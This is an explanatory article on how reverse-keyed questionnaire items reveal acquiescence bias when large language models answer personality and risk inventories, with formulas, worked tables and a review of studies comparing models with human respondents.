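# Reverse-keyed items and misleading internal consistency when language models answer psychological questionnaires

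## Questionnaires, scoring keys and language models as respondents

Reverse-keyed items are statements in a psychological questionnaire that a person high in the measured trait should disagree with. Test makers mix them with forward-keyed items so that a habit of agreeing with everything shows up in the answers. Researchers now give the same questionnaires to large language models, which often agree with both kinds of item or disagree with both. Their scores can then look orderly without reflecting any trait.

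Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use the items "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". Both concern neuroticism, a proneness to anxiety, anger and low mood, and people answer each on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). The first item is forward-keyed because agreement counts towards a high neuroticism score. The second is reverse-keyed because agreement counts towards a low score, even though the item doesn't contain the word "not". Before averaging, the scorer recodes the answers to reverse-keyed items by subtracting each from 6, so a 2 becomes a 4 and a 5 becomes a 1.

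| Respondent | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | "I keep my cool", recoded | Neuroticism score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worrier | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| A calm person | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Agrees with everything | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Disagrees with everything | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Neutral on everything | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The last three respondents get the same score, but their unrecoded answers differ. Konstabel, Lönnqvist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring single constructs by single items*, therefore use the mean of a person's unrecoded answers as a rough index of acquiescence, the tendency to agree whatever the item says. For these three respondents, the means are 5, 1 and 3.

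### Traits, scales, reliability and validity

A trait is a lasting disposition on which individuals differ. Psychologists cannot observe traits directly, so they infer them from behaviour or, more easily, from answers to questionnaires. The items that count towards one trait form a scale, and the scoring key lists the direction in which each item counts. An inventory is a questionnaire that contains several scales. Most of the inventories that researchers give to language models cover the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Some divide each of the five into narrower facets, such as anxiety and anger within neuroticism.

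Reliability is the consistency of a scale's results. Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, single out two common kinds. A scale has test-retest reliability if the same respondent gets about the same score when retaking it later, for example after a month. It has internal consistency if respondents who score high on one recoded item tend to score high on the rest. Researchers usually measure internal consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which Lee Cronbach introduced in 1951, and conventionally consider values close to 1 good.

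Validity is the separate question of whether a scale measures what it should. Researchers have no direct measurement of a trait to check the scale against, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic account of how to argue for a scale's validity without one. In practice, researchers check whether scores correlate with measures that theory links to the trait, and don't correlate with measures that theory doesn't link to it.

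A scale can easily be reliable without being valid. Suppose all ten items of a worry scale are forward-keyed, and the scale is given to a thousand people who worry equally but differ in how readily they say yes. People who say yes readily score high on every item, and people who are reluctant to say yes score low on every item. The items therefore vary together and alpha is high, but the scale has measured readiness to agree instead of worry.

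### Why test makers balanced their keys

Reverse-keyed items are older than Cronbach's alpha. Rensis Likert, after whom the agree-disagree format is named, suggested that half of an attitude scale should refer to the opposite pole, so that researchers could tell people who answered honestly from people who agreed with anything (Elek, Cígler and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items*). In papers of 1946 and 1950, Cronbach described response sets, which are habits or passing dispositions that lead a person to answer differently than if the same content came in another form. Samuel Messick's encyclopedia entry *Response Sets* lists a dozen, including guessing and preferences for the middle option or the extremes. The first one Cronbach studied was acquiescence, the tendency to agree, in true-false examinations. A student who marks "true" when in doubt gets the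 true statements right by luck and the false ones wrong, so the false statements better separate strong students from weak ones. Psychologists initially took acquiescence for a stable difference in how likely people are to agree with items they don't know how to answer, as Messick wrote in *The Psychology of Acquiescence* (1966). Cronbach objected to response sets because two people with the same ability or trait would get different scores. In 1950 he proposed changing the format, giving clearer directions and using separate correction scores.

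The F Scale of 1950, a measure of authoritarian attitudes, made the problem famous because all its items were keyed in the same direction. Sorrentino, Prott and colleagues (2025), in *A New Measure of Authoritarianism*, call response bias the scale's best-known criticism and note that its makers had acknowledged the issue. An Educational Testing Service report, *The Measurement of Authoritarian Attitudes*, warned that the scale's correlations with ethnocentrism, misanthropy and rigidity might reflect acquiescence more than item content. Bob Altemeyer's successor scale had about 30 items with a counterbalanced key, and Konstabel and colleagues now describe an even split between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items as good practice. With such a split, a habit of agreeing raises the score on the forward-keyed half and, after recoding, lowers it on the other half. Konstabel and colleagues also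 warn that the two effects cancel fully only if both halves invite acquiescence equally, which is improbable. There is some evidence that keying direction also affects prediction. In *True or False Keying Direction and Acquiescence* (2024), three-item reverse-keyed scales correlated almost twice as strongly with a standardised test of language and mathematics as forward-keyed ones did, though the gap shrank after correction for acquiescence. Yet mixed keys commonly lower internal consistency in people as well, and Elek and colleagues find no consensus on whether to use them.

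### The inventories that recur

Much of the work on language models draws on the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection of questionnaire items. Its 50-item version of the Big Five Markers has ten items per trait, with answers from "Very Inaccurate" to "Very Accurate". Forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items mostly alternate, to make people attend to the content. The share of reverse-keyed items, or keying proportion p, varies by scale. It is 0.5 for extraversion, 0.4 for agreeableness and conscientiousness, 0.3 for intellect/imagination (the Markers' name for openness) and 0.8 for emotional stability.

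The IPIP-NEO-300 is much longer, with six facets for each of the Big Five and ten items for each facet. Lewis Goldberg built it as a free counterpart to a commercial inventory, the NEO PI-R. Johnson (2014), in *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model*, reports that Goldberg began each facet with the five items that correlated most positively with the commercial facet score and the five that correlated most negatively. Goldberg then departed from this equal split where items keyed in one direction did substantially better, and he replaced items that lowered alpha. The resulting key is nearly balanced, with p between 0.4 and 0.6 for every trait; neuroticism has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items. For his own 120-item version, Johnson ranked a high alpha above a balanced key, and the four items that remain for anxiety are all forward-keyed.

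"Worry about things" appears in both inventories. It is forward-keyed in the IPIP-NEO, which scores neuroticism, and reverse-keyed in the Markers, which score emotional stability. An item's direction therefore depends on both the item and the scale. Renaming a trait after its opposite pole flips every key but doesn't change the raw answers.

The third family is the Big Five Inventory (BFI). The original version has 44 items, with eight to ten per trait. Christopher Soto and Oliver John's successor, the BFI-2, has 60 items.

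### Putting a questionnaire to a language model

According to the IPIP website, the order of the items and the number of answer options have little effect on results for human respondents. Researchers can't assume the same for a language model. The model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Software then picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Anything in the text can shift the probabilities, so a researcher has to make several decisions that don't arise with human respondents.

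One choice is the wording of the prompt. The Markers' printed instruction tells people to compare themselves with others of the same sex and roughly the same age, but a model has no definite sex or age to use for the comparison. Prompts for models usually give less guidance and restrict the reply more. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) uses a template that introduces a statement with "I see myself as someone who" and allows only five exact replies, from "Disagree strongly" to "Agree strongly". Huang and colleagues tested how much such choices matter by crossing five instructions, five phrasings of the items, ten languages, five ways of labelling the options and two option orders, for a total of 2,500 combinations. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model of 2023, only 7 of 135 comparisons of mean scores differed by more than 0.15 of a point. They concluded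 that the model was satisfactorily reliable on the BFI, both in internal consistency and over time. Their test showed that scale scores change little when the format changes, but a model that agreed with every statement would pass it perfectly, since its scores would depend only on the key.

The researcher also decides whether to start a new conversation for each item (a fresh context) or to put all items in one conversation, where earlier answers remain visible (a shared context). Meyer and colleagues use fresh contexts as their standard and sequential presentation as a check. Huang and colleagues instead supplied 17 to 27 items at a time in random order, to imitate a person with a page of questions and a limited memory. *CAPE* (2025), a framework for testing personality in context, keeps earlier exchanges because people use chatbots over many turns. The choice affects how consistency can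 be interpreted. When a model's first answer is part of the input for its second, the two may match because of the transcript rather than anything lasting in the model.

Researchers can take a model's answer from the text it writes or from the probabilities it assigns to the options. For written answers, Meyer and colleagues used software that blocks every output except the valid options when the models ran on their own machines, and extracted the number from the reply when the models were commercial. Probabilities also show how close the second most likely option was to the first. In one condition, *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* drops the agreement scale, gives the model a scenario, and computes the probability it assigns to each of five ready-made replies. On the BFI, Huang and colleagues found no significant difference between average scores from written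 answers and from probabilities.

Temperature controls how the software picks tokens. At zero it always picks the most probable token, and at higher settings it picks less probable ones more often. Meyer and colleagues kept temperature at zero to remove sampling noise. *CAPE* does the same except when testing the effect of temperature, for which it uses 0.5, 1 and 1.5. *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models* (2025) made temperature the main variable and regressed each trait score on it. Internal consistency depends on differences between respondents, but a model at temperature zero should give the same answer each time it gets the same prompt, so repeating the prompt adds no respondents. The differences have to come from using several models, running a model at a higher temperature, or instructing it to answer as different people. The respondent unit of a study is whatever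 the researcher counts as one respondent.

Instructions of that last kind are persona prompts. *PTCBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for the stability of personality scores, uses the same template with and without a persona. Its opening line either tells the model that it is a person with certain traits or, for the default state, tells it to be itself and consider the context of a personality test. Huang and colleagues tried assigned personalities, fictional or historical characters, and emotional settings. Meyer and colleagues used no personas, because they consider a model's default behaviour the most relevant to its actual use, and treated each of 56 models as a single respondent.

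The scores have two main uses. The first is profiling, which studies the model itself. Researchers have used human instruments to describe models as agreeable, risk-averse or politically liberal. These descriptions are relevant to how people use the models and judge their safety. A recent example is *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for the cultural values of language models. It considers whether the validity of human instruments carries over to models at all, and cites Meyer and colleagues as direct evidence.

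The second purpose is simulation, in which the model stands in for human participants. In *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025), the prompt contains one real person's answers to 20 Big Five items, such as "You are the life of the party: Disagree". The model then role-plays that person and rates statements from a different psychological scale. In profiling, a habit of agreeing can make one model look more neurotic than another merely because the questionnaire has more forward-keyed than reverse-keyed items. In simulation, every persona runs on the same model, so a habit they all share shifts the whole sample, and one that varies with the persona can be mistaken for a difference between people.

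## What counts as agreeing with opposite statements

Whether agreeing with two statements is a contradiction depends on how the statements are logically related. A test maker who wants to reverse "I am talkative" can negate it ("I am not talkative"), use a polar opposite ("I am quiet"), or write a different statement that belongs to the other end of the scale ("I avoid crowds"). The scoring key reverses all three in the same way, even though each has a different logical relation to the original statement.

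| Statement paired with "I am talkative" | Kind of reversal | Can both be true? | Can both be false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am not talkative" | Negation | No | No |
| "I am quiet" | Polar opposite | No | Yes |
| "I avoid crowds" | Other reverse-keyed item | Yes | Yes |

Only a statement and its negation, such as "I am talkative" and "I am not talkative", strictly contradict each other. Exactly one of them is true of any person, so accepting both is an error, and so is rejecting both. Elek and colleagues distinguish this from contrariety, where two statements cannot both be true but can both be false. Their example is "small" and "large", since many things are neither. Similarly, someone who talks an ordinary amount can sensibly reject both "talkative" and "quiet", but accepting both is inconsistent if the two words mark opposite ends of one scale. Accepting or rejecting both "I am talkative"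 and "I avoid crowds" is not inconsistent, because a person can chatter among friends and stay away from crowds. The crowds item belongs on an extraversion scale because people who agree with it tend to agree less with the forward-keyed items. Someone who agrees with both departs from this statistical pattern in human answers but does not contradict themselves.

An item's grammar doesn't reliably show whether it negates another item. *CAPE* quotes two openness items, "Do not like poetry" and "Love to daydream". The first contains "not" and is reverse-keyed, but it doesn't negate the second, and plenty of daydreamers dislike poetry. "Unhappy" looks like the negation of "happy" but is its polar opposite, since a person in a neutral mood is neither. "Dead" and "alive" have different roots, yet a person must be one or the other. "I am not very happy" can describe any mood from indifference to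 misery.

Elek and colleagues borrow an illustration from Kam, Meyer and Sun (2021), who asked people about their height. A person of average height disagrees with "I am tall" and with "I am short", and agrees with "I am not tall" and with "I am not short". All four answers are correct, but they fit a standard factor model poorly, because the model assumes that agreement with one pole falls steadily as agreement with the other rises. Listeners also often infer more from a negation than it logically implies. "I am not big" suggests "I am small", but "I am not small" doesn't suggest "I am big". Speakers generally treat only a few word pairs, such as "good" and "bad", as exact opposites.

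Elek and colleagues offer these effects as hypotheses, and how much they matter in real questionnaires is unknown, but they help in interpreting a model's answers. It may be sensible to reject both poles or to agree with two negated statements. Agreeing with both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet" is much harder to justify, although a respondent who picks 4 for each may mean "often, depending on the company". Because a single pair is rarely strong evidence, most researchers average over many items.

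### Four numbers from two averages

Let F be a respondent's mean raw answer to the forward-keyed items and R the mean raw answer to the reverse-keyed items, both on a scale from 1 to 5. Meyer and colleagues start from a simple model in which each answer reflects a trait level T plus a constant lean b towards one end of the scale. Apart from random noise, this gives

F = T + b and R = (6 − T) + b.

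Adding the two equations removes the trait, and subtracting them removes the lean. Four measures follow:

- Agree bias = F + R − 6
- Bias estimate = (F + R)/2 − 3, which is half the agree bias
- Keying gap = F − R
- Trait estimate = 3 + (F − R)/2

The bias estimate and the trait estimate come from Meyer and colleagues. Agree bias comes from *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023), which defines it as the mean recoded answer to forward-keyed items minus the mean recoded answer to reverse-keyed items. Recoding turns R into 6 − R, so that definition gives the same number.

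Suppose a model averages F = 4.2 on the forward-keyed items and R = 3.4 on the reverse-keyed items. Its agree bias is 1.6, its bias estimate 0.8, its keying gap 0.8 and its trait estimate 3.4. The bias estimate and the keying gap are equal here only by coincidence. The model looks high in the trait if only the forward-keyed items are scored (4.2), but low if only the reverse-keyed items are scored (6 − 3.4 = 2.6). The agree bias is the difference between those two scores, and the trait estimate is their midpoint.

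An ordinary scale score equals the trait estimate plus (1 − 2p) times the bias estimate, where p is the proportion of reverse-keyed items. The bias cancels out only when p = 0.5. For this model, the score ranges from 2.6 to 4.2 depending on p. The same two averages would give 3.72 with p = 0.3, as on the intellect/imagination scale of the Markers, and 2.92 with p = 0.8, as on their emotional stability scale.

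| Respondent | F | R | Agree bias | Bias estimate | Keying gap | Trait estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model above | 4.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| Consistent high scorer | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Always answers 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Always answers 1 | 1 | 1 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Always answers 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Five of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested returned the same number for every item of the IPIP-NEO-300. If that number is 5, agree bias reaches its maximum of 4 and the problem is obvious. If it is 3, every measure of bias is zero, even though the answers reveal nothing about the respondent. Someone who truly sits in the middle of the trait gets the same figures, and so, over many items, does someone who picks answers uniformly at random. An agree bias near zero is therefore reassuring only if the answers also change with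 the content of the items. A keying gap well away from zero is one sign that they do. The gap can't show this for a respondent near the middle of the trait, so one has to look at how the answers vary from item to item.

The limits of the answer scale can also make trait estimates misleading. F and R must both be between 1 and 5, so the distance of the trait estimate from 3 plus the size of the bias estimate can't exceed 2. With a bias estimate of 0.8, the trait estimate must be between 1.8 and 4.2, and with a bias estimate of 2, it must be exactly 3. These limits alone make a strongly biased model look moderate on every trait.

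A non-zero bias estimate does not always come from a habit of agreeing or disagreeing. Anything that pushes F and R in the same direction affects b, including the wording of the items. Kam's person of average height might answer 2 to both "I am tall" and "I am short", for an agree bias of −2, but 4 to both of the negated statements, for an agree bias of +2. Average human answers to the same items indicate how large this wording effect is likely to be, because individual leanings largely cancel in the average. Meyer and colleagues put the mean absolute bias of the average human respondent at only 0.09 across the instruments that had enough items of both kinds.

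### Three models against a million people

The first systematic comparison of this sort was the one by Sühr and colleagues. They used the 50-item Markers and a public file of 1,015,342 human responses collected online. The models were the June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2. They gave the models no persona and treated each as one individual. (Sühr and colleagues published the paper in conference proceedings in November 2025, when these models were already more than two years old.)

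Agree bias averaged close to zero among people, but it was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Sühr and colleagues tested these values by finding where each model fell in the human distribution. They could reject the hypothesis that the values for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 came from that distribution (p < 0.005). GPT-4 had a stronger agree bias than 89% of people, but the difference was not statistically significant.

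Their formula pools all 50 items, so some real trait differences affect the result. The five scales have different proportions of forward- and reverse-keyed items, so the forward-keyed items draw more heavily on some traits and the reverse-keyed items on others. For example, under the Markers' own key, a perfectly consistent respondent who scores 4.5 on agreeableness, conscientiousness and intellect, and 3 on extraversion and emotional stability, gets a pooled agree bias of about 0.4 despite having no tendency to agree. A good part of GPT-4's 0.6 could come from this effect. The other two models' 1.5 could not come from it alone, because the highest value a perfectly consistent respondent can reach under that key is about 1.1. Computing agree bias separately for each trait avoids the problem.

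The treatment of missing answers has the opposite effect. Sühr and colleagues recorded a 3 when a GPT model's reply didn't match one of the answer codes. Each 3 pulls F or R towards the middle, which tends to shrink the measured bias, so a model that refused every question would have a measured agree bias of zero.

Sühr and colleagues illustrate their finding with the statements "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted". The averages show that two of the models answered the two halves of the questionnaire in a combination that almost no human produces. They can't show that the models agreed with both statements in pairs as stark as this one, because most reverse-keyed items are not the direct opposite of any forward-keyed item. Testing whether models accept opposites requires first matching each statement with its opposite.

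### Matched pairs

*CAPE* includes a small test of this kind in an appendix. Its questionnaire has 120 items, from which the researchers drew 38 pairs with similar meanings ("You take charge" and "You try to lead others") and 73 opposed pairs ("You distrust people" and "You trust what people say"). A model passes a similar pair if both answers fall on the same side of 2.5, and an opposed pair if they fall on different sides. The models were consistent on the similar pairs but struggled with the opposed ones.

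A habit of agreeing produces that contrast. A respondent who always answers 5 passes every similar pair and fails every opposed one. A respondent who picks among the five answers at random passes about 52% of the similar pairs and 48% of the opposed ones. A model that merely failed to understand the items would score more like the random respondent.

The cut-off is slightly off because it counts a neutral answer, 3 on this scale, as agreement. This should matter little in practice, since the models chose the neutral option only two or three times in 120 items. A more serious worry is that the test works only on raw answers, and the scores *CAPE* defines elsewhere are recoded. After recoding, a consistent respondent's answers to an opposed pair fall on the same side of the scale, so the test would count them as a failure. *CAPE* also describes its opposed pairs as logically inconsistent, which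 is too strong for the example, because a person may be wary of people in general and still believe most of what they say.

In its main experiments, *CAPE* gave the questionnaire to seven models several times, with and without the earlier questions and answers in view. When the order of the answer options changed between runs, GPT-4-Turbo gave identical answers in all three runs on 45% of the items without this history and on 91% with it. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the share rose from 12% to 59%. Researchers report this kind of stability more often than logical consistency between paired items. *CAPE* concludes from the paired items that a visible history increases stability but does not guarantee logical consistency, since a model can repeat the same contradictory answers in every run.

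A model that sees its earlier answers can even become the respondent who always answers 3. In another experiment, the researchers falsified the transcript to show that the model had chosen the neutral option for every earlier item. Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B then chose only the neutral option, which would give them an agree bias of zero by the formulas above. The two GPT models chose it about 30 to 35 times, up from two or three.

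Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025) used a much larger set of pairs in *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*. They repeated a 2004 study that had led to HEXACO, a model of personality with six traits instead of five. They replaced the 310 human participants with 310 agents, each of them GPT-4 prompted with a short invented biography. The agents' occupations roughly followed the 2021 census of England and Wales. Each agent rated how accurately 1,710 adjectives described it, on a nine-point scale, and gave a reason for each rating. The adjectives included 342 pairs of antonyms, such as "kind" and "unkind".

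For each pair, Mercer and colleagues computed a consistency score from 0 to 1. Ratings x and y that mirror each other exactly score 1, and each point of discrepancy lowers the score by 0.125, so the score is 1 − |x + y − 10|/8. Here x + y − 10 is the agree bias for a single pair on a nine-point scale, but because the formula takes its absolute value, the score doesn't show whether the agent accepted both words or rejected both.

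Average scores for the pairs ranged from 0.06 to 0.99, and 83% of the pairs reached 0.75, which Mercer and colleagues count as strong consistency. The agents' overall average was 0.812. For comparison, two independent random ratings would score 0.63 on average, and an agent that chose the midpoint for every adjective would score a perfect 1. An agent that mildly accepted both words, rating each one step above the midpoint, would score exactly 0.75. GPT-4 with a biography clearly did better than chance on most pairs, but the 83% could include a good deal of mild agreement with both words.

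The pairs at the bottom of the ranking show why the direction matters.

- "Derogatory" and "underogatory" had the lowest score, 0.06. More than 80% of the agents rated both as extremely inaccurate. Mercer and colleagues blame the second word, for which the Oxford English Dictionary has a single example, from 1659.
- "Ladylike" and "unladylike" came next at 0.289. Of the 200 agents that answered inconsistently, 199 were male, and nearly all of them rejected both words. Female agents did the same with "manly" and "unmanly".
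- "Impressionable" and "unimpressionable" scored 0.309 because agents accepted both. They took the first to mean open to new ideas and the second to mean not easily swayed.

Mercer and colleagues attribute the second result to rigid ideas about gender in the model. That may be right, but a man can say that neither "ladylike" nor "unladylike" describes him without contradicting himself. Only the third pair shows agreement with both poles, and the agents' reasons suggest a preference for flattering interpretations more than a general habit of saying yes. Agents with longer biographies were generally more consistent, perhaps because the detail in the prompt gave the model more to base its answers on. However, this is only a correlation, and longer biographies may have differed in other ways.

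### How consistent people are

People also contradict themselves. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, asked 46 adults to answer 25 dilemmas, mostly to see whether a language model could predict each person's answers after reading an interview with them. Ten of the dilemmas formed five mirrored pairs. Each pair posed the same trade-off twice in different forms. For example, a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later appeared again with the options in a different order and another kind of reward. One pair set privacy against usefulness and reversed the statement the second time. A person counted as consistent if both answers expressed the same stance.

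People were consistent on 32.6% of the pairs. Someone answering at random would be consistent on about 29%, given the number of options and the stances Su and colleagues assigned to them. With 46 people and five pairs, the difference is well within sampling error. GPT-5 was more consistent than the people it was meant to imitate. Its predictions were consistent on 48.3% of the pairs when it was given the full interview, and on 60.0% when it was given no information about the person and answered as an ordinary respondent would.

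A result this close to chance suggests that people did not see the two dilemmas in a pair as the same question. Someone may well be patient about money and impatient about something else. The scoring was also somewhat strict. In one pair, a person who chose to give the money to charity could not count as consistent, because the other dilemma had no such option. So if a model takes different sides on two dilemmas, or agrees with both "You distrust people" and "You trust what people say", that alone does not show that it has a defect people lack.

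The human figure comes from dilemmas, not personality items, so it is not a reason to excuse the agree bias of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. On the Markers, which allow a direct comparison with people, those two models failed it. Ordinary human inconsistency also has no fixed direction. A person accepts one statement too readily and rejects the next, and over 50 items most of these slips cancel, which is why human agree bias averages close to zero. A value of 1.5 requires slips that mostly go the same way. Even if people did lean that far, the comparison would only show that their scores had the same fault. A person or model that gets 4.2 from one half of a scale and 2.6 from the other has no clear score on the trait.

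## Separating trait from response bias across models

Researchers who profile language models mostly want to compare them, for instance to say that one is more neurotic than another. Response bias distorts these comparisons only when it differs between models, because a bias that every model shared equally would move all scores on a scale by the same amount. Meyer and colleagues therefore ask how much models differ in bias and how much they differ in the trait. They estimate both from a single correlation between F and R, the mean raw answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

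### The measurement model

The equations for F and R in the previous section follow from one for single answers:

answer = m + k(T − m) + b + e

- m is the midpoint of the answer scale, which is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5.
- k is the item's key, +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one.
- T and b are the respondent's trait level and constant lean, as before.
- e is noise, meaning anything else that affects the answer to that particular item.

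Without noise, a respondent with a trait level of 4 and a bias of 0.5 would answer 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5 on a forward-keyed item and 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5 on a reverse-keyed one. The trait moves the two answers apart, while the bias raises both. The equation also applies to choices between gambles. If the risky gamble is option B in one problem and option A in the next, a respondent who likes risk switches from B to A, while one who favours the letter B chooses B both times.

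Over many items the noise averages out, which leaves the earlier equations, F = T + b and R = (6 − T) + b. The covariance of F and R across respondents is positive if those with a high F tend to have a high R, and negative if they tend to have a low R. The constant 6 doesn't vary, so it drops out:

Cov(F, R) = Cov(T + b, −T + b) = −Var(T) + Cov(T, b) − Cov(b, T) + Var(b) = Var(b) − Var(T)

The sign of the correlation between F and R therefore shows which kind of variation is larger. The correlation would be −1 among people who differed only in how much they worry, and +1 among people who differed only in how readily they say yes.

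To get from the sign to a percentage, Meyer and colleagues assume that trait and bias are independent. F and R then both have the variance Var(T) + Var(b), and their correlation is

ρ = (Var(b) − Var(T)) / (Var(b) + Var(T)).

Adding 1 to both sides and halving gives the share of the variance that is due to bias:

bias share = Var(b) / (Var(b) + Var(T)) = (1 + ρ) / 2

A correlation of +0.81 gives a bias share of 90.5%, and a correlation of −0.82 gives 9%. Leftover noise pulls the correlation towards zero and the share towards 50%, which makes models and people look more alike than they are. Meyer and colleagues consider this effect negligible on the IPIP-NEO-300, which has at least 24 items keyed in each direction for every trait.

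### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

The human answers came from 20,993 people in Johnson's public archive. All 56 models had undergone instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Meyer and colleagues took the 46 open models from Hugging Face, a public repository, and included nearly every suitable model with 1 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), among them Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2 and Google's Gemma 3. The ten proprietary models were three Claude models from Anthropic, three GPT-5.4 models from OpenAI, two Qwen models from Alibaba, one Gemini model from Google and xAI's Grok 4.2. The proprietary models answered the personality inventory on 15 April 2026 and the risk questionnaires and tasks on 27 May. Several of these developers have since released newer generations, which the results don't cover.

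Each model received each item in a fresh context, at temperature zero, with the same wording people had seen. The system message instructed the model to act as a respondent and to return only one of the valid answers.

| Trait | ρ, all 56 models | Bias share | ρ, 51 models | Bias share | ρ, people | Bias share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | 86.5% | +0.63 | 81.5% | −0.73 | 13.5% |
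| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | 82% | +0.57 | 78.5% | −0.74 | 13% |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | 90.5% | +0.74 | 87% | −0.75 | 12.5% |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | 80.5% | +0.55 | 77.5% | −0.69 | 15.5% |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | 84% | +0.59 | 79.5% | −0.82 | 9% |

The bias shares in the table are calculated from the rounded correlations. Meyer and colleagues report shares of 81–90% for models and 9–16% for people. People who agree more with the forward-keyed items agree less with the reverse-keyed ones, as the inventory's designers intended, whereas models that agree more with one kind also agree more with the other on all five traits. The lowest 95% confidence limit for the full panel, a correlation of +0.42 for agreeableness, still corresponds to a bias share of 71%.

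The columns for 51 models leave out the five constant responders: Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Gemma-3-1B, SmolLM3-3B, Ministral-8B and TildeOpen-30B. Their trait estimates are all exactly 3, so they can increase the variance of the bias but add little to the variance of the trait. Without them, every correlation is 0.06 to 0.10 lower but still clearly positive.

The estimates for individual models show the same pattern. People vary widely on the trait and have response bias close to zero, whereas models cluster around the middle of the trait and vary widely in bias, in both directions. Some are biased towards disagreement, unlike the three older models that Sühr and colleagues tested, which were all biased towards agreement.

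### Size and capability

Among the open models, larger ones were only slightly less biased. The correlation between a model's absolute bias and the logarithm of its parameter count ranged from −0.14 to −0.25 across the five traits, so size accounts for roughly 2% to 6% of the variation in bias. None of the correlations was statistically significant, but with 46 models a correlation has to reach about 0.29 to be significant, so a modest benefit of size remains possible.

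Proprietary models were less biased than open ones. The difference was significant for agreeableness (p = 0.007) and neuroticism (p = 0.028), although the second result would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing five traits. Meyer and colleagues conclude that greater capability lowers the bias, but that even the most capable models in the panel are still outside the human range.

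That conclusion depends on which human baseline is used. Compared with the median person, the proprietary models had about the same absolute bias on agreeableness and conscientiousness, about twice as much on openness and extraversion, and something in between on neuroticism. Their bias looked larger next to that of an average respondent, whose answers are the means of everyone's answers. Meyer and colleagues favour this second comparison because averaging removes noise, but averaging also cancels out most of people's real bias. *SENNA Inventory for the Assessment of Social and Emotional Skills* reports that among public-school students in Brazil, the acquiescence index averaged 2.95 on a scale with a midpoint of 3, with a standard deviation of 0.37. The average student's bias was only 0.05, so most individual students had a much larger one. Noise matters less, because even if random error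 moved each answer by a full point, it would typically shift a bias estimate based on 60 items by only about 0.13. Comparing a single model with the average person therefore makes the model look more unusual than comparing it with individual people would.

The evidence is better for a difference in the correlation between F and R. This correlation was still positive among the ten proprietary models, though weaker than among the open ones. In people it is strongly negative. Ten models are too few for a formal test, and Meyer and colleagues treat this result as descriptive.

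### One model, two profiles

If response bias dominates, a model's profile should depend on whether one scores the forward-keyed or the reverse-keyed items. Meyer and colleagues checked this by scoring every model separately on each kind of item. They used 14 instruments that contain both kinds: the five personality traits, three facets of impulsivity, four facets of sensation seeking and two tasks with choices between gambles.

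The gap between the two profiles is proportional to the absolute bias. Averaged over the instruments, this bias ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 across the models, compared with 0.09 for the average human respondent. The mean was 0.48 for open models and 0.23 for proprietary ones, though the two halves still produced clearly different profiles for both Claude Opus and GPT-5.4. The bias was larger on the risk instruments (0.51) than on the personality inventory (0.30), perhaps because training data contain more about personality tests and how people answer them.

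Decisions from Description, one of the gambling tasks, is weak evidence because its forward-keyed and reverse-keyed problems also differ in whether the gambles involve gains or losses. A respondent who takes more risks with losses than with gains would show a gap there without favouring either letter. The five personality traits don't have this problem. The recoded score from the reverse-keyed items is 6 − R, so its correlation with F is −ρ. Scores from the two halves therefore correlate between −0.61 and −0.81 across the 56 models, whereas in people they correlate between +0.69 and +0.82. For example, the models that look most neurotic on one half of the neuroticism items tend to look least neurotic on the other half.

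This is why someone can manufacture a profile by choosing items. Take two invented models and score them with the formula from the previous section:

| | Trait | Bias | Forward-keyed items only | Balanced key | Reverse-keyed items only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.2 | +0.6 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Model B | 3.4 | −0.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

The same answers can make model A look far more neurotic than model B on a scale of forward-keyed items, but less neurotic than B, by a larger gap, on a scale of reverse-keyed items. A researcher can produce this result unintentionally by using an existing short scale, such as Johnson's four forward-keyed anxiety items, because the scale's keying is already fixed. Across all 29 instruments in the study, keying also predicts almost perfectly how internally consistent the models appear to be.

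### Testing the argument

The bias share is a ratio, so it can be high because bias varies a lot or because the trait varies very little. For example, if bias has a standard deviation of 0.25, the bias share is 15% when the trait's standard deviation is 0.6 and 86% when it is 0.1. Models do seem to differ little on these inventories. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) attributes only 3% of total score variance to differences between 244 models. But low trait variance can't be the whole explanation, because the open models were also more biased in absolute terms than the median person.

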